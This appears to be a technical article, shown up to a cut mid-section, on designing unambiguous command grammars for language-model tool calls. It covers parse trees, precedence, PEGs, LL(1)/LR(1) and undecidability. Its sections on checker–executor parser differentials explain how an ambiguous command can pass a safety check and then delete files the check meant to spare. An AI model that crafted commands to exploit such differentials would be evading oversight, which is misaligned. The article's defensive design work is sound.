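# Ambiguity and unique parsing in the structured outputs of language models

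## What it means for a command to have one reading

A structured output is text that a language model writes in a fixed format so that a program can act on it. The most common kind is the tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The model only writes the call, and other software carries it out, for example by looking up the weather, refunding an order or deleting a file. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes how the application sends the model a list of tools, the model returns a call, and the application's code executes the call and sends back the result.

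Often more than one program handles that text. A checker is the program or person that decides whether a command may run, and an executor is the program that runs it. If the checker reads a command as harmless but the executor reads the same characters differently, the check provides no protection. This problem is older than language models. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) treated it as a basic requirement that the parts of a system interpret the messages between them identically. They observed that differences tend to stay hidden because non-malicious traffic rarely exposes them.

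### From tokens to an action

A model might operate a file manager through a single tool that takes one line in a small command language. If the model writes `delete all except signed and drafts`, the line passes through six stages.

| Stage | What exists at that point | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | a sequence of items from the model's vocabulary | the serving software, which joins them into text |
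| Text | everything the model wrote, the call included | a tool parser, which looks for the call |
| Delimited tool call | the command line alone | the checker's parser, the executor's parser, any person who approves calls |
| Parse tree | the words of the command, grouped | an evaluator, which looks up the names |
| Typed values | a set of file numbers | the checker's rules, the executor's delete routine |
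| Action | a changed folder | the file system |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. At each step, as *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes it, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula converts the scores to probabilities, and a sampler picks one token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026), a mathematical study of generation under a grammar, represents the conversion to text as a function τ that maps each token to a string. The text of a token sequence y₁, y₂, …, y_T is then the concatenation τ(y₁)τ(y₂)…τ(y_T), which does not mark where one token ends and the next begins. The text is identical whether the model produced "drafts" as one token or as "dra" followed by "fts", so a program that starts from the text cannot determine which tokens the model produced.

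Finding a call in a model's output already requires interpreting the text, and two deployments of the same model may use different programs to do it. In vLLM, an open-source server for language models, a tool parser on the server extracts calls from the model's raw text, and the caller's application is responsible for running them, according to vLLM's *Tool Calling*. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling & Reasoning Parsing* describes how, in the company's Dynamo serving software, either Dynamo's own parser or the underlying engine's parser can extract the calls.

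The model usually outputs a tool name with arguments in JSON, a text notation for nested data, and the application parses the arguments before using their values. OpenAI also offers custom tools that take plain text, and developers can attach a grammar to them. The file manager here is one of these tools.

Parsing the command normally takes two passes, as *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) explains. A lexer first splits the characters into terminals, the smallest units of the grammar, and syntax analysis then works on those. Here the terminals are words such as `delete`, `all` and `except`. Programmers often call terminals tokens too, but they are different from the model's tokens. For example, "dra" could be a model token, but it has no meaning in the command language.

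From the third row of the table onwards, the checker and the executor may each use separate code to build a tree from the same line of text.

### One command, two trees

A grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings belong to a language and how the parts of each string fit together. Alpay and Senturk use the standard definition, a tuple G = (N, Σ, P, S), where N is a set of nonterminals (symbols still to be expanded), Σ is a set of terminals, P is a set of rules, and S is the start symbol. Command formats usually use context-free grammars, in which every rule has a single nonterminal on its left and can be applied to that symbol regardless of the symbols around it.

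The file manager's grammar for sets of files has one nonterminal and three rules:

```
Set → Set "except" Set
Set → Set "and" Set
Set → name
```

A `name` is any label the folder defines, and a command is the word `delete` followed by one Set. The operator `except` removes the files on its right from the files on its left, and `and` puts two sets together. In this folder, `all` is files 1 to 10, `signed` is files 1 to 3, and `drafts` is files 9 and 10.

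A parse tree shows which rules built a string, and therefore how its parts group. The grammar permits two parse trees for `all except signed and drafts`. The diagrams below show both, with the top of each tree at the left margin and the files each Set stands for beside it.

The five-file tree, which groups the words as all except (signed and drafts):

```
Set                       {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}
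├─ Set ── all             {1, 2, ..., 10}
├─ except
└─ Set                    {1, 2, 3, 9, 10}
   ├─ Set ── signed       {1, 2, 3}
   ├─ and
   └─ Set ── drafts       {9, 10}
```

The seven-file tree, which groups them as (all except signed) and drafts:

```
Set                       {4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10}
├─ Set                    {4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10}
│  ├─ Set ── all          {1, 2, ..., 10}
│  ├─ except
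│  └─ Set ── signed       {1, 2, 3}
├─ and
└─ Set ── drafts          {9, 10}
```

Under the five-file tree, the command deletes files 4 to 8 and keeps the drafts. Under the seven-file tree, it deletes files 4 to 10, including the drafts. A human reader might reject the seven-file reading because nobody would bother to add "and drafts" when the drafts are already in the set, but a parser does not check for this redundancy.

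An ambiguous grammar is one that gives at least one string two or more parse trees, and this one qualifies. Ambiguity is a matter of trees, and the order in which someone applies the rules has no bearing on it. Expanding the left-hand Set before the right-hand one, or after it, yields the same tree. To compare like with like, theorists always expand the leftmost nonterminal first; each tree then has exactly one derivation. The derivations of the two trees above start differently:

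```
Set ⇒ Set except Set ⇒ all except Set ⇒ all except Set and Set
Set ⇒ Set and Set ⇒ Set except Set and Set ⇒ all except Set and Set
```

Both lines reach the same intermediate string and continue identically from there. The finished command doesn't show which line produced it, so whoever receives it has to choose one.

Longer commands have many more parse trees. Alpay and Senturk count the trees for a grammar with the rules S → SS, S → a and S → b, where a string of n letters has Cₙ₋₁ parse trees. Here Cₖ is the k-th Catalan number, (2k)! / (k! (k+1)!), which counts the ways of bracketing k + 1 items in pairs. The same count applies to the file manager's commands, because their trees also branch in two until they reach the names. A command with three names has 2 trees, one with four has 5, one with five has 14 and one with ten has 4,862.

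Many of those trees select the same set of files. `delete signed and drafts and all` has two trees, but the command deletes everything under either one, because grouping does not change the result of a union. An ambiguous grammar can therefore cause no problems for a long time, until someone adds an operator like `except`, for which grouping can change the result. Designers also have no general test for ambiguity, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar is ambiguous.

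Suppose a checker runs before the executor and refuses any deletion that includes a draft. The checker parses the command and happens to build the five-file tree. Since files 4 to 8 don't include the drafts, files 9 and 10, it approves the command and passes the text along. The executor parses the text again, builds the seven-file tree, and deletes files 4 to 10, including both drafts.

It is hard to say which component failed, because the rule about drafts was correct, the checker applied it correctly to its tree, and each parser returned a tree that the grammar permits. In a log, the approved and executed commands would match character for character. The error arose because the checker approved a tree but sent text, which the executor could parse differently. Replacing the checker with a person would not have helped either, because someone who sees `delete all except signed and drafts`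 in a confirmation box will probably read it the ordinary English way, as sparing the drafts, and click yes.

### Unique parsing, agreement and intent

"The command has one reading" can mean three things. The first is unique parsing, which means that the grammar gives each string one tree. This depends on the grammar alone. The second is agreement, which means that two programs compute the same tree from the same bytes. If they read the bytes differently, the mismatch is called a parser differential. The third concerns intent, and means that the tree matches what the author of the command meant. When a model writes the command on someone's behalf, the practical test of intent is whether the command, parsed that way, does what that person asked for.

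Unique parsing does not bring the other two with it. Here are two repairs of the file manager's grammar:

```
Left-grouping:    Set → Set "except" name | Set "and" name | name
Right-grouping:   Set → name "except" Set | name "and" Set | name
```

(The vertical bar separates alternative rules.) Each grammar gives every string it accepts exactly one tree, and both accept the same strings, namely names with `except` or `and` between them. But the left-grouping grammar must split the command at its last operator, which produces the seven-file reading, while the right-grouping grammar must split it at its first, which produces the five-file reading. If the checker uses the right-grouping grammar and the executor uses the left-grouping one, the drafts disappear as before, even though no grammar in the system is ambiguous. Comparing which strings the two programs accept would not reveal the difference.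 Neither would constrained decoding, because, as Alpay and Senturk prove, grammars with the same language allow the same next tokens at every step.

If both programs use the left-grouping grammar, they parse the command the same way and delete the same seven files. Those files include the drafts, even if the user had asked the model to spare both the signed files and the drafts.

Two search systems can each give a query exactly one reading, and those readings can differ. PubMed, the search service for medical literature, applies its operators from left to right unless the query has parentheses. The National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, documented this rule in 1997, and a more recent library guide from the University of Missouri–St. Louis gives the same one. The search program PLWeb Turbo applies AND before OR, according to its *Precedence Rules*. PubMed therefore parses `asthma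 OR cough AND children` as (asthma OR cough) AND children, while PLWeb Turbo parses it as asthma OR (cough AND children). A record that mentions asthma but not children matches in PLWeb Turbo but not in PubMed.

Two search systems can group the terms of a query in the same way and still not match what the user meant. The PubMed tutorial *Introduction to Boolean Logic* includes the query `salmonella AND hamburger OR eggs`. PubMed reads it left to right and finds records with both salmonella and hamburger, plus every record about eggs, whether or not it mentions salmonella. PLWeb Turbo's operator ranking produces the same grouping. A user looking for salmonella in either food gets the wrong results from both systems and has to write `salmonella AND (hamburger OR eggs)`.

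A checker and an executor can also agree without unique parsing, if both use the same version of a parser that always resolves an ambiguous string the same way. This agreement is useful, but it can fail if only one of them is updated. For example, a notice in University of Galway Library's *Scopus search issue* warned users that Scopus, Elsevier's database of research literature, would gradually change the precedence of its Boolean operators from late 2025 to early 2026, which can change how the same query is read. A checker that kept the old order would start to misread queries it had previously read correctly.

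In security work, the damage has come from programs that read the same input differently. Several tools that Sassaman and colleagues reviewed parsed database queries to screen them for injected code, but they used a different grammar from the database they were protecting, and none of their designers had proved the two grammars equivalent. The same report describes a request to a certificate authority, which vouches for websites' identities, to certify a name with a zero byte in the middle. The authority's software read the whole name, which ended in a domain the applicant controlled, and signed the certificate. Some browsers treated the zero byte as the end of the name and saw only the part before it, which was the address of a well-known payment company. The programs disagreed only about where the name ended, not about operators or grouping.

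Matching the user's intent is the property that parsing can do least to ensure. When the application fixes the function in advance, vLLM guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". A model that writes `delete all` when the user wanted to delete only the drafts has produced the wrong command, even though the command has a single parse tree and every program interprets it the same way.

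Vagueness in the user's request is a different problem, which arises before there is any command to parse. In an example from OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models*, a user asks what the weather is like today, and the model, which has instructions to ask when a request is ambiguous, asks which city the user means and whether to answer in Celsius or Fahrenheit. No grammar could have supplied the city. Similarly, the request "get rid of everything except the signed ones and drafts" can be grouped in two ways, so the model has to choose one or ask. Once it has chosen, the command language should let it write that choice in a form that no later program can group differently.

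## Designing a command grammar with one parse tree per string

The file manager's grammar is ambiguous because nothing in a command shows how its parts group. A designer can require brackets, build the grouping into the grammar's rules, put each operator in front of its operands, or ask the model for the tree in JSON. Each of these gives every command a single tree, but they differ in command length and in what happens when the model makes a mistake.

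### Compulsory brackets

The simplest repair puts brackets around every use of an operator:

```
Set → "(" Set "except" Set ")"
Set → "(" Set "and" Set ")"
Set → name
```

The five-file command becomes `delete (all except (signed and drafts))` and the seven-file command becomes `delete ((all except signed) and drafts)`. A parser can find the main operator by counting open brackets, because only the main operator has exactly one open. The same count works on each smaller bracketed set inside, so no string has two trees. The parser now rejects the old line `delete all except signed and drafts`.

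Every operator now needs two extra characters, and models sometimes miscount brackets. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, had seven models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters close the nested brackets in a line of Python. All seven were always right when the line needed one or two closing brackets. Most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right. These models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they are a reason to keep nesting shallow.

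A miscount is also a fairly safe mistake. If the model leaves out one bracket, the brackets no longer match, so the parser rejects the command and no files are deleted. A model can still put brackets around the wrong pair, which no grammar can detect.

### Precedence and associativity

Most programming languages let authors leave brackets out and rank the operators instead. Precedence is the ranking: the operator with higher precedence takes its operands first. Associativity settles how operators of equal rank group, from the left or from the right. A designer can build both into a grammar by giving each rank its own nonterminal:

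```
Set   → Set "except" Group | Group
Group → Group "and" Item | Item
Item  → name | "(" Set ")"
```

A Group can contain `except` only inside brackets. In `all except signed and drafts`, `all except signed` therefore cannot be the left side of `and`, so only the five-file tree remains. An author who wants the seven-file tree has to write `(all except signed) and drafts`.

An operator's associativity depends on the side on which its rule recurs. Here Set recurs to the left of `except`, so `all except signed except drafts` excludes the signed files, then the drafts, and the command deletes files 4 to 8. With the rule `Set → Group "except" Set`, the parser would group `signed except drafts` first. None of the three signed files is a draft, so that group would contain all three, and the command would delete files 4 to 10, including the drafts.

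The layered grammar does not lengthen commands that use the default grouping. But the ranking appears only in the grammar. If the designer had swapped the two layers, the same five words would have selected seven files. An author who assumes the wrong ranking still writes a valid command with one tree, and so gets no error message.

This happens with `find`, the GNU project's program for locating files. Its expressions combine tests, such as `-name`, with actions, such as `-print`. According to GNU's *Combining Primaries With Operators*, "and" ranks above "or", which `find` writes as `-o`, and two items with no operator between them count as joined by "and". Consider this command:

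```
find . -name afile -o -name bfile -print
```

The command `find . -name afile -o -name bfile -print` prints only the files called bfile, because an implicit "and" ties `-print` to `-name bfile`. A reader can easily mistake it for a request to print files with either name. Youngman (2016) added a warning about this command to the manual and put the same explanation in its list of non-bugs. GNU also lists `-delete` as an action, so the same misreading can lead a user to delete the wrong files.

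MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for operator precedence errors. In one of its real cases, a product failed to check a reverse DNS lookup properly because of such an error, which let people bypass access restrictions. CIRCL's copy of the entry, *CWE-783 Operator Precedence Logic Error*, recommends regularly bracketing sub-expressions, especially in security-critical code.

That advice works only if authors remember it. A grammar with compulsory brackets enforces it by rejecting commands that omit them, whereas a layered grammar would silently apply its default. The extra characters are justified for deletions, payments and permissions. For a search that anyone can repeat, a layered grammar is usually enough.

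A compromise is to require brackets only where grouping can change the result:

```
Set   → Item | Item "except" Item | Union
Union → Union "and" Item | Item "and" Item
Item  → name | "(" Set ")"
```

This grammar accepts `signed and drafts and all` without brackets but rejects `all except signed and drafts`.

### Prefix notation

In prefix notation the operator comes before its operands, and brackets become unnecessary:

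```
Set → "except" Set Set
Set → "and" Set Set
Set → name
```

The five-file command is `delete except all and signed drafts`, and the seven-file command is `delete and except all signed drafts`. Both are as short as the ambiguous original. Every operator takes exactly two sets, so a parser can count how many sets are still missing, and a command that has lost a word fails to parse. Each operator must take a fixed number of sets because if `and` could take two or three, `and and a b c d` would have two trees, depending on which `and` took three.

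Unbracketed prefix commands are a problem mainly for human readers. Someone who has to approve `delete except all and signed drafts` may well think it spares everything. A bracketed prefix form, called an S-expression, is easier to follow: `(except all (and signed drafts))`. It also lets operators take any number of operands, because the closing bracket marks the end of the list.

It is less clear whether prefix notation makes writing easier for a model. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) argues that expressions with a long right-hand side are hard in infix notation, where operators go between operands, because the model must choose the operator before it has written that side. The paper also points out that in prefix notation the model has to plan ahead for both operands, regardless of which is longer.

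Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, found a similar asymmetry when one model described an arithmetic expression in prose and another tried to recover it. The second model recovered right-branching trees less accurately than left-branching ones of the same size. The five-file tree branches to the right, but their result concerns prose and might not hold for a command notation.

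### An explicit tree in JSON

A designer can also have the model write out the tree. In the grammar below, a `string` is a name in quotation marks:

```
Set → "{" '"op"' ":" Op "," '"left"' ":" Set "," '"right"' ":" Set "}"
Set → string
Op  → '"except"' | '"and"'
```

The five-file command then looks like this, without the word `delete`:

```
{"op":"except","left":"all",
 "right":{"op":"and","left":"signed","right":"drafts"}}
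```

Braces group terms as brackets would, and the labels `left` and `right` show which set files are removed from and which set specifies the files to remove. A later section covers JSON's own problems, such as duplicate keys. The table compares the lengths, excluding the word `delete` and any optional whitespace in the JSON.

| Notation | Characters in the five-file command | Terminals for n names |
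|---|---|---|
| Original, ambiguous | 28 | 2n − 1 |
| Compulsory brackets | 32 | 4n − 3 |
| Layers | 28 | 2n − 1, plus 2 for each pair of brackets |
| Prefix | 28 | 2n − 1 |
| JSON tree | 82 | 12n − 11 |

JSON is about three times as long here, but models have been trained on a great deal of it. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) replaced JSON with two compact formats, TOON and TRON, in four tool-use benchmarks. When only the tool descriptions and results changed format, TRON cut total tokens by up to 27 percent, and accuracy ranged from 3 points above JSON's to 14 points below it. When the models also had to write their calls in the compact formats, some of the savings were lost. A call that failed to parse set off another round of reasoning, and Qwen3-32B used up to 11 percent more tokens than with JSON.

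Familiarity with a notation also affects how well models read it. Suau and colleagues found that Qwen3 models of 14 to 32 billion parameters recovered 85 to 88 percent of expressions from S-expressions or JSON, 18 to 20 percentage points more than from the best prose descriptions. Models below 4 billion parameters did about as well with prose as with the structured notations, because they were not fluent in those notations.

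Models writing in an unfamiliar notation can carry over habits from other languages. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) found stray Markdown backticks in 5.9 percent of the failures under one prompting strategy when models wrote TLA+, a language for specifying systems. A small new language can still work well if it leaves few choices open. *Anka* (2025) describes a data-processing language with exactly one form for each operation and reports that the restricted syntax substantially improved the accuracy of model-written code.

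None of these studies compares the four repairs on the same commands, so a designer has to run that test. It should count wrong trees as well as rejected commands. *DSL-Bench* (2026), which tested models on a range of specialised languages, found that substantially more of the code parsed than was correct. Results also varied more between languages than between models.

### Where ambiguity comes back

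Even after the operators parse unambiguously, new features can make the grammar ambiguous again. In the rules below, `?` marks an optional part and `*` marks a part that may occur zero or more times.

Optional parts cause trouble when two of them look alike. Suppose the file manager gains a `list` command with an optional folder and an optional label:

```
Command → "list" Folder? Label?
Folder  → name
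Label   → name
```

In `list drafts`, the word `drafts` could name a folder or a label. The rule `"list" ("in" name)? ("labelled" name)?` removes this ambiguity by requiring a keyword before each name.

A repeated part that can itself be empty is worse, because it produces infinitely many trees. If a command ends in `Flag*` and the rule for flags is `Flag → "quietly"?`, then `delete drafts` can be parsed as having no flags, one empty flag, two empty flags, and so on. The designer should make `Flag` non-empty, since the star already makes flags optional.

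Alternatives overlap when the same text fits more than one of them. With `Target → Label | Filename`, where both are plain words, `delete drafts` could mean deleting every file with the label "drafts" or a single file called "drafts". Requiring quotation marks around file names removes this overlap. Joining two unambiguous grammars, for instance to combine the commands of two tools, can also create overlaps. Tratt warns in *Direct Left Recursive Parsing Expression Grammars* that a combined grammar may contain ambiguities that neither part had.

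The dangling else is a well-known problem with optional parts that nest. Suppose the file manager allows conditions, with an optional `else`:

```
Command → "if" Test "then" Command
Command → "if" Test "then" Command "else" Command
```

In `if locked then if signed then archive else delete`, the `else` can belong to either `if`. For a file that is not locked, the command deletes the file if the `else` belongs to the outer `if`, and does nothing if it belongs to the inner one. Programming languages usually attach it to the nearest `if`. As Ford (2004), in *Parsing Expression Grammars*, observes, this traditionally takes either an informal rule outside the grammar or a much longer and more obscure grammar. A command language can simply require a closing word:

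```
Command → "if" Test "then" Command ("else" Command)? "end"
```

The position of `end` now shows where the inner condition stops.

Ambiguity can also arise before parsing, when the lexer splits text into terminals. If labels may contain spaces, `signed and drafts` could be three terminals or a single label. If a label may be called "and", the lexer could read that word as either a keyword or a label. Reserving the keywords and putting labels in quotation marks prevents both ambiguities.

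A fixed rule such as "take the longest match" also gives a single answer, but it can be wrong. Ford gives an example from C++, where programmers had to write `vector<vector<float> >` with a space between the last two brackets. Without the space, the lexer read `>>` as the bit-shift operator, because it did not take the surrounding nesting into account.

### Ordered choice

Parsing expression grammars (PEGs), which Ford introduced in 2004, describe how to recognise a string, whereas context-free grammars describe how to generate one. The two differ mainly in how they handle alternatives. In a context-free grammar, `e₁ | e₂` permits either alternative, but in a PEG, `e₁ / e₂` means that the parser tries e₁ first and tries e₂ from the same starting point only if e₁ fails. Repetition is greedy, taking as many matches as it can. The parser never has two ways to continue, so a string has one tree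 or none.

Here is the file manager's language as a PEG, leaving out the treatment of spaces and assuming that a `name` is never a keyword:

```
Command ← "delete" Set !.
Set     ← Group ("except" Group)*
Group   ← Item ("and" Item)*
Item    ← "(" Set ")" / name
```

The first rule ends with `!.`, which succeeds only if no text is left. This check is easy to forget because a PEG can succeed without reading the whole input. If the model misspells a label and writes `delete all except singed`, the repetition in the second rule finds no valid Group after `except`, so it matches zero times and still succeeds. Without `!.`, the parser would accept the command as `delete all`.

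The rules for Set and Group use repetition because a PEG cannot use a rule that begins with itself. To recognise a Set, the parser would first have to recognise a Set, and it would never finish. With repetition, `all except signed except drafts` yields a flat list of three groups, so the specification has to state that the evaluator subtracts from left to right. Otherwise, two evaluators could select different files from the same tree.

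A practical advantage of PEGs is that they can be parsed in linear time, though this takes extra memory. CPython, the standard implementation of Python, switched to a PEG parser in version 3.9. PEGs can describe every language that a deterministic context-free grammar can, and some that no context-free grammar can. Ford suspected that some context-free languages have no PEG, but had no proof. Kim and Park (2026) proved it in *Separating Parsing Expression Grammars using Cell-Probe Lower Bounds* by constructing such a language specially. A command designer is unlikely to encounter one like it.

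Critics object that ordered choice hides ambiguity. *Environment-Sensitive Lexicographic Disambiguation for Contextual Parsing* (2026) describes PEG ambiguity as "encoded away via rule ordering". The file manager's overlapping rule, now written `Target ← Label / Filename`, tries the label first, so `delete drafts` deletes every file labeled "drafts". If a programmer swaps the alternatives while tidying the grammar, the same command deletes one file called "drafts". Both versions accept the same strings and give each a single tree, so the programmer gets no warning that the meaning has changed.

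Reordering alternatives can also change which strings the grammar accepts. In Ford's example, `A ← a b / a` matches all of "ab", while `A ← a / a b` stops after the "a" and never tries the longer alternative. *Structured Grammars are Effective* (Bílka, 2012) calls this prefix hiding and notes that always taking the longest alternative does not fully solve it.

Ford accepts that designers of a PEG must work out whether they can safely swap two alternatives, and that no algorithm can decide this in general. He replies that it is equally hard to decide whether two alternatives in a context-free grammar are ambiguous. He hopes for tools that give cautious answers to both questions in common cases. He also points out that a PEG states its priorities precisely, whereas the C++ standard relies on an informal rule that text which could be either a statement or a definition counts as a definition.

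The reply shows that PEGs are no harder to analyse, but the objection about warnings still stands. A parser generator for context-free grammars can report a conflict when alternatives overlap, while an ordinary PEG tool treats the first matching alternative as the intended one. A designer can get the benefits of a PEG and avoid most of this risk by starting each alternative with a different word. The order of the alternatives then makes no difference, and the grammar is close to LL(1), a much older design target.

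### LL(1) and LR(1) as targets

Some restricted classes of grammar are always unambiguous, and a program can check whether a grammar belongs to one of them, even though there is no general test for ambiguity. The best known of these classes are LL(1) and LR(1).

An LL(1) parser reads from left to right and chooses each rule by looking only at the next terminal. Write FIRST(α) for the terminals that can begin a string built from α, and FOLLOW(A) for whatever can come directly after A, including the end of the input. For any two alternatives A → α | β, the grammar must meet these conditions:

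- FIRST(α) and FIRST(β) have no terminal in common.
- At most one of α and β can be empty.
- If β can be empty, FIRST(α) and FOLLOW(A) have nothing in common.

The right-grouping grammar from the previous section fails the first condition, because all three of its alternatives begin with a name:

```
Set → name "except" Set | name "and" Set | name
```

When the parser sees `all`, it can't tell which alternative to choose. The repair is to take the shared beginning out of the alternatives, which is called left factoring. Here ε stands for the empty string:

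```
Set  → name Rest
Rest → "except" Set | "and" Set | ε
```

After a name, the next terminal is `except`, `and` or the end of the input, and each selects one alternative. The new grammar accepts the same strings and groups their parts the same way.

The prefix grammar is LL(1) as it stands, since its three alternatives begin with `except`, `and` and a name. The bracketed grammar needs factoring, because two of its alternatives begin with an opening bracket.

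*On the Relation between Context-Free Grammars and Parsing Expression Grammars* (2013) establishes a direct correspondence between LL(1) grammars and PEGs. An empty alternative has to come last in the PEG because it always succeeds. The paper also shows that the correspondence does not hold for strong LL(k) grammars, which use more lookahead, regardless of how their alternatives are ordered.

An LR(1) parser also reads from left to right, but it can read a whole phrase before choosing a rule. It keeps the parts it has recognised on a stack. At each step it either shifts, which moves the next terminal onto the stack, or reduces, which replaces the right side of a rule on top of the stack with the nonterminal on the rule's left side. It can look one terminal ahead to decide.

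The original file-manager grammar leaves such a parser with a conflict. Suppose it has read `all except signed`, so that its stack holds

```
Set except Set
```

and the next terminal is `and`. If it reduces, `all except signed` becomes one Set, and the result is the seven-file tree. If it shifts, `signed` joins `drafts`, and the result is the five-file tree. The grammar allows both, which is called a shift/reduce conflict.

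With the layered grammar, the stack at the same point holds

```
Set except Group
```

The parser may reduce this to a Set only if the next terminal is `except`, a closing bracket or the end of the input. Since the next terminal is `and`, the parser can only shift, so there is no conflict. The layered grammar is not LL(1), because two of its rules begin with the nonterminal they define, but an LR(1) parser can handle such rules.

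If either kind of check finds no conflict, the grammar is unambiguous, because the parser never has more than one possible move. But a conflict does not prove that the grammar is ambiguous. *A Bit of Nondeterminism Makes Pushdown Automata Expressive and Succinct* (2021) mentions the language of all strings with n a's followed by either n or 2n b's. This language has a simple unambiguous grammar but no LR(1) grammar, because a parser would have to choose in advance whether to match each a with one b or two. For a command language, though, a conflict is normally reason enough to change the design.

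### When no unambiguous grammar will do

Removing ambiguity can make a grammar far larger. In *A Lower Bound on Unambiguous Context Free Grammars via Communication Complexity*, Mengel and Vinall-Smeeth (2024) studied strings of 2n letters, each a or b, that contain a pair of a's exactly n places apart. The smallest ambiguous grammar for these strings has size proportional to log n, but they proved that the size of any unambiguous grammar for them grows exponentially with n.

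A string may contain several such pairs, and the small grammar has a tree for each. To get one tree, the grammar has to single out one pair, for example the first, by ruling out any earlier ones. Conditions of the form "at least one of these fields must match" have the same structure, so they are better left to the checker's rules, which can test them after parsing.

For some languages no unambiguous context-free grammar exists at any size. Theorists call these languages inherently ambiguous. The standard example consists of the strings aⁱbʲcᵏ, with i, j and k at least 1, in which i = j or j = k. A natural grammar has one branch for each condition:

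```
S → P C | A Q
P → "a" P "b" | "a" "b"
C → "c" C | "c"
A → "a" A | "a"
Q → "b" Q "c" | "b" "c"
```

The string `aabbcc` meets both conditions, so one tree pairs its a's with its b's and another pairs its b's with its c's. The grammar cannot remove this overlap by restricting the second branch to strings where i and j differ, because those strings do not form a context-free language.

Other repairs fail too. *A Bit of Nondeterminism* credits the 1969 proof to Maurer. A common version of the argument starts with any grammar for the language and a large number n.

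1. In the string aⁿbⁿcⁿ⁺ⁿ!, only i = j holds. Since n is large, some nonterminal in its tree must recur inside itself in a way that adds equal numbers of a's and b's. Repeating that loop enough times leads to a string with n + n! of each letter.
2. In the string aⁿ⁺ⁿ!bⁿcⁿ, only j = k holds. Its tree must contain a loop that adds equal numbers of b's and c's, and repeating it leads to the same final string.
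3. A single tree cannot contain both loops. Running each once more would give a string with more b's than a's and more b's than c's, which is not in the language.

The final string therefore has two trees, whatever the grammar.

Counting strings can also show that a language is inherently ambiguous. For an unambiguous grammar, the numbers of strings of each length are the coefficients of a power series that solves a system of polynomial equations. *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) explains that a language whose series solves no such system is inherently ambiguous. The test can miss inherently ambiguous languages, including the standard example, whose series is a simple ratio of polynomials.

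A command format could have this problem if it took a list of files, a list of new names and a list of dates, and required the number of names to equal the number of files or the number of dates. A PEG could parse it by always trying to match the names to the files first, but it would then silently prefer that reading when all three lists have the same length. A designer can avoid this by changing the language so that each case begins with a different word, such as `match-files` or `match-dates`.

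## Checking a grammar for ambiguity

A designer who has repaired a grammar will want a program to confirm that it is now unambiguous, but no program can do this for every context-free grammar. *Analyzing Ambiguity of Context-Free Grammars*, by Brabrand, Giegerich and Møller, dates this result to 1962 and credits it to Cantor, Floyd, and Chomsky and Schützenberger. Programs can still determine whether many individual grammars are ambiguous, and a designer who knows what each kind of check proves can usually get a firm answer for a small command language.

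### Why no general test exists

The proof starts from a puzzle called the Post correspondence problem, which Emil Post introduced in 1946. The puzzle gives a finite list of pairs of strings. The solver has to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first strings joined together spell the same text as the second strings joined together. Here is a list with two pairs:

| Pair | First string | Second string |
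|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | ba | a |

The sequence 1, 2 is a match, because a + ba and ab + a both spell "aba". A list has no match if the second string in every pair is longer than the first. No algorithm can decide for every list whether it has a match. Any computer program can be turned into a list whose matches spell out a complete run of that program until it halts, so such an algorithm could also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do.

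The list above translates into a grammar, in which spaces only separate the symbols:

```
S → A | B
A → a A 1 | ba A 2 | a 1 | ba 2
B → ab B 1 | a B 2 | ab 1 | a 2
```

A writes first strings and B writes second strings. Both also write the number of each pair they use at the far end, so the numbers come out in reverse order. The match 1, 2 gives these derivations:

```
A ⇒ a A 1  ⇒ a ba 2 1
B ⇒ ab B 1 ⇒ ab a 2 1
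```

Both end in `aba21`, which therefore has one tree through A and another through B.

The proof must also show that ambiguity has no other source. In a string that A produces, the last digit shows which pair A used first. The character before it shows whether A stopped there (a letter) or continued (another digit). The same reasoning applies to the shorter string left after removing that pair's text and digit, so A gives each of its strings only one tree, as does B. A string with two trees must therefore come from both A and B. Its digits give one sequence of pairs, and joining either the first strings or the second strings of those pairs in order produces its letters, so the sequence is a match.

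The grammar is therefore ambiguous exactly when the list has a match. This construction works for any list, so a general test for ambiguity would solve every Post correspondence problem, which no algorithm can do.

The impossibility is one-sided. A program can go through all strings in order of length, parse each one and stop at the first with two trees. If the grammar is ambiguous, the program eventually finds such a string, but if the grammar is unambiguous, the program may run forever. Nor is there a formula that gives a safe stopping length for every grammar, because searching up to that length would be a general test. Even a tiny grammar can hide its ambiguity for a while:

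```
S → A | B
A → xxxxxxx A | xxxxxxx
B → xxxxxxxxxxx B | xxxxxxxxxxx
```

A produces x's in multiples of 7 and B in multiples of 11, so the shortest ambiguous string has 77 letters. A search of every string up to 50 letters would find no ambiguity.

### What a pass and a failure mean

Four kinds of check are available, and it makes sense to try them in this order.

| Check | If it finds nothing | If it reports a problem |
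|---|---|---|
| LL(1) or LR(1) table | The grammar is unambiguous | The grammar may be ambiguous |
| Search of all strings up to length k | No string of length k or less is ambiguous | The grammar is ambiguous |
| Conservative approximation | The grammar is unambiguous | The grammar may be ambiguous, unless the tool confirms an example |
| Random strings, with a parser that returns all trees | None of the strings tried is ambiguous | The grammar is ambiguous |

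#### Parse tables

Parser generators build an LL(1) or LR(1) table anyway, so checking it for conflicts takes almost no extra work. But the absence of conflicts proves the grammar unambiguous only if the tool checked the grammar as written. Many generators let the designer declare precedence separately, and then resolve the affected conflicts without reporting them. If the tool reports no conflicts after such declarations, this parser always makes one choice, but another team could load the same rules with different declarations and get different trees.

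Many unambiguous grammars fail the LR(1) check. Brabrand and colleagues tried it on 35 grammars that Schmitz had collected, mostly fragments of programming languages. Of the 24 unambiguous grammars, only 5 had no LR(1) conflicts. An unambiguous fragment for Java's modifiers had 49. The fragments were chosen because they seemed interesting, so a language designed for LR(1) from the start should do much better.

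Palindromes over a and b show how an unambiguous grammar can fail:

```
P → a P a | b P b | a | b | ε
```

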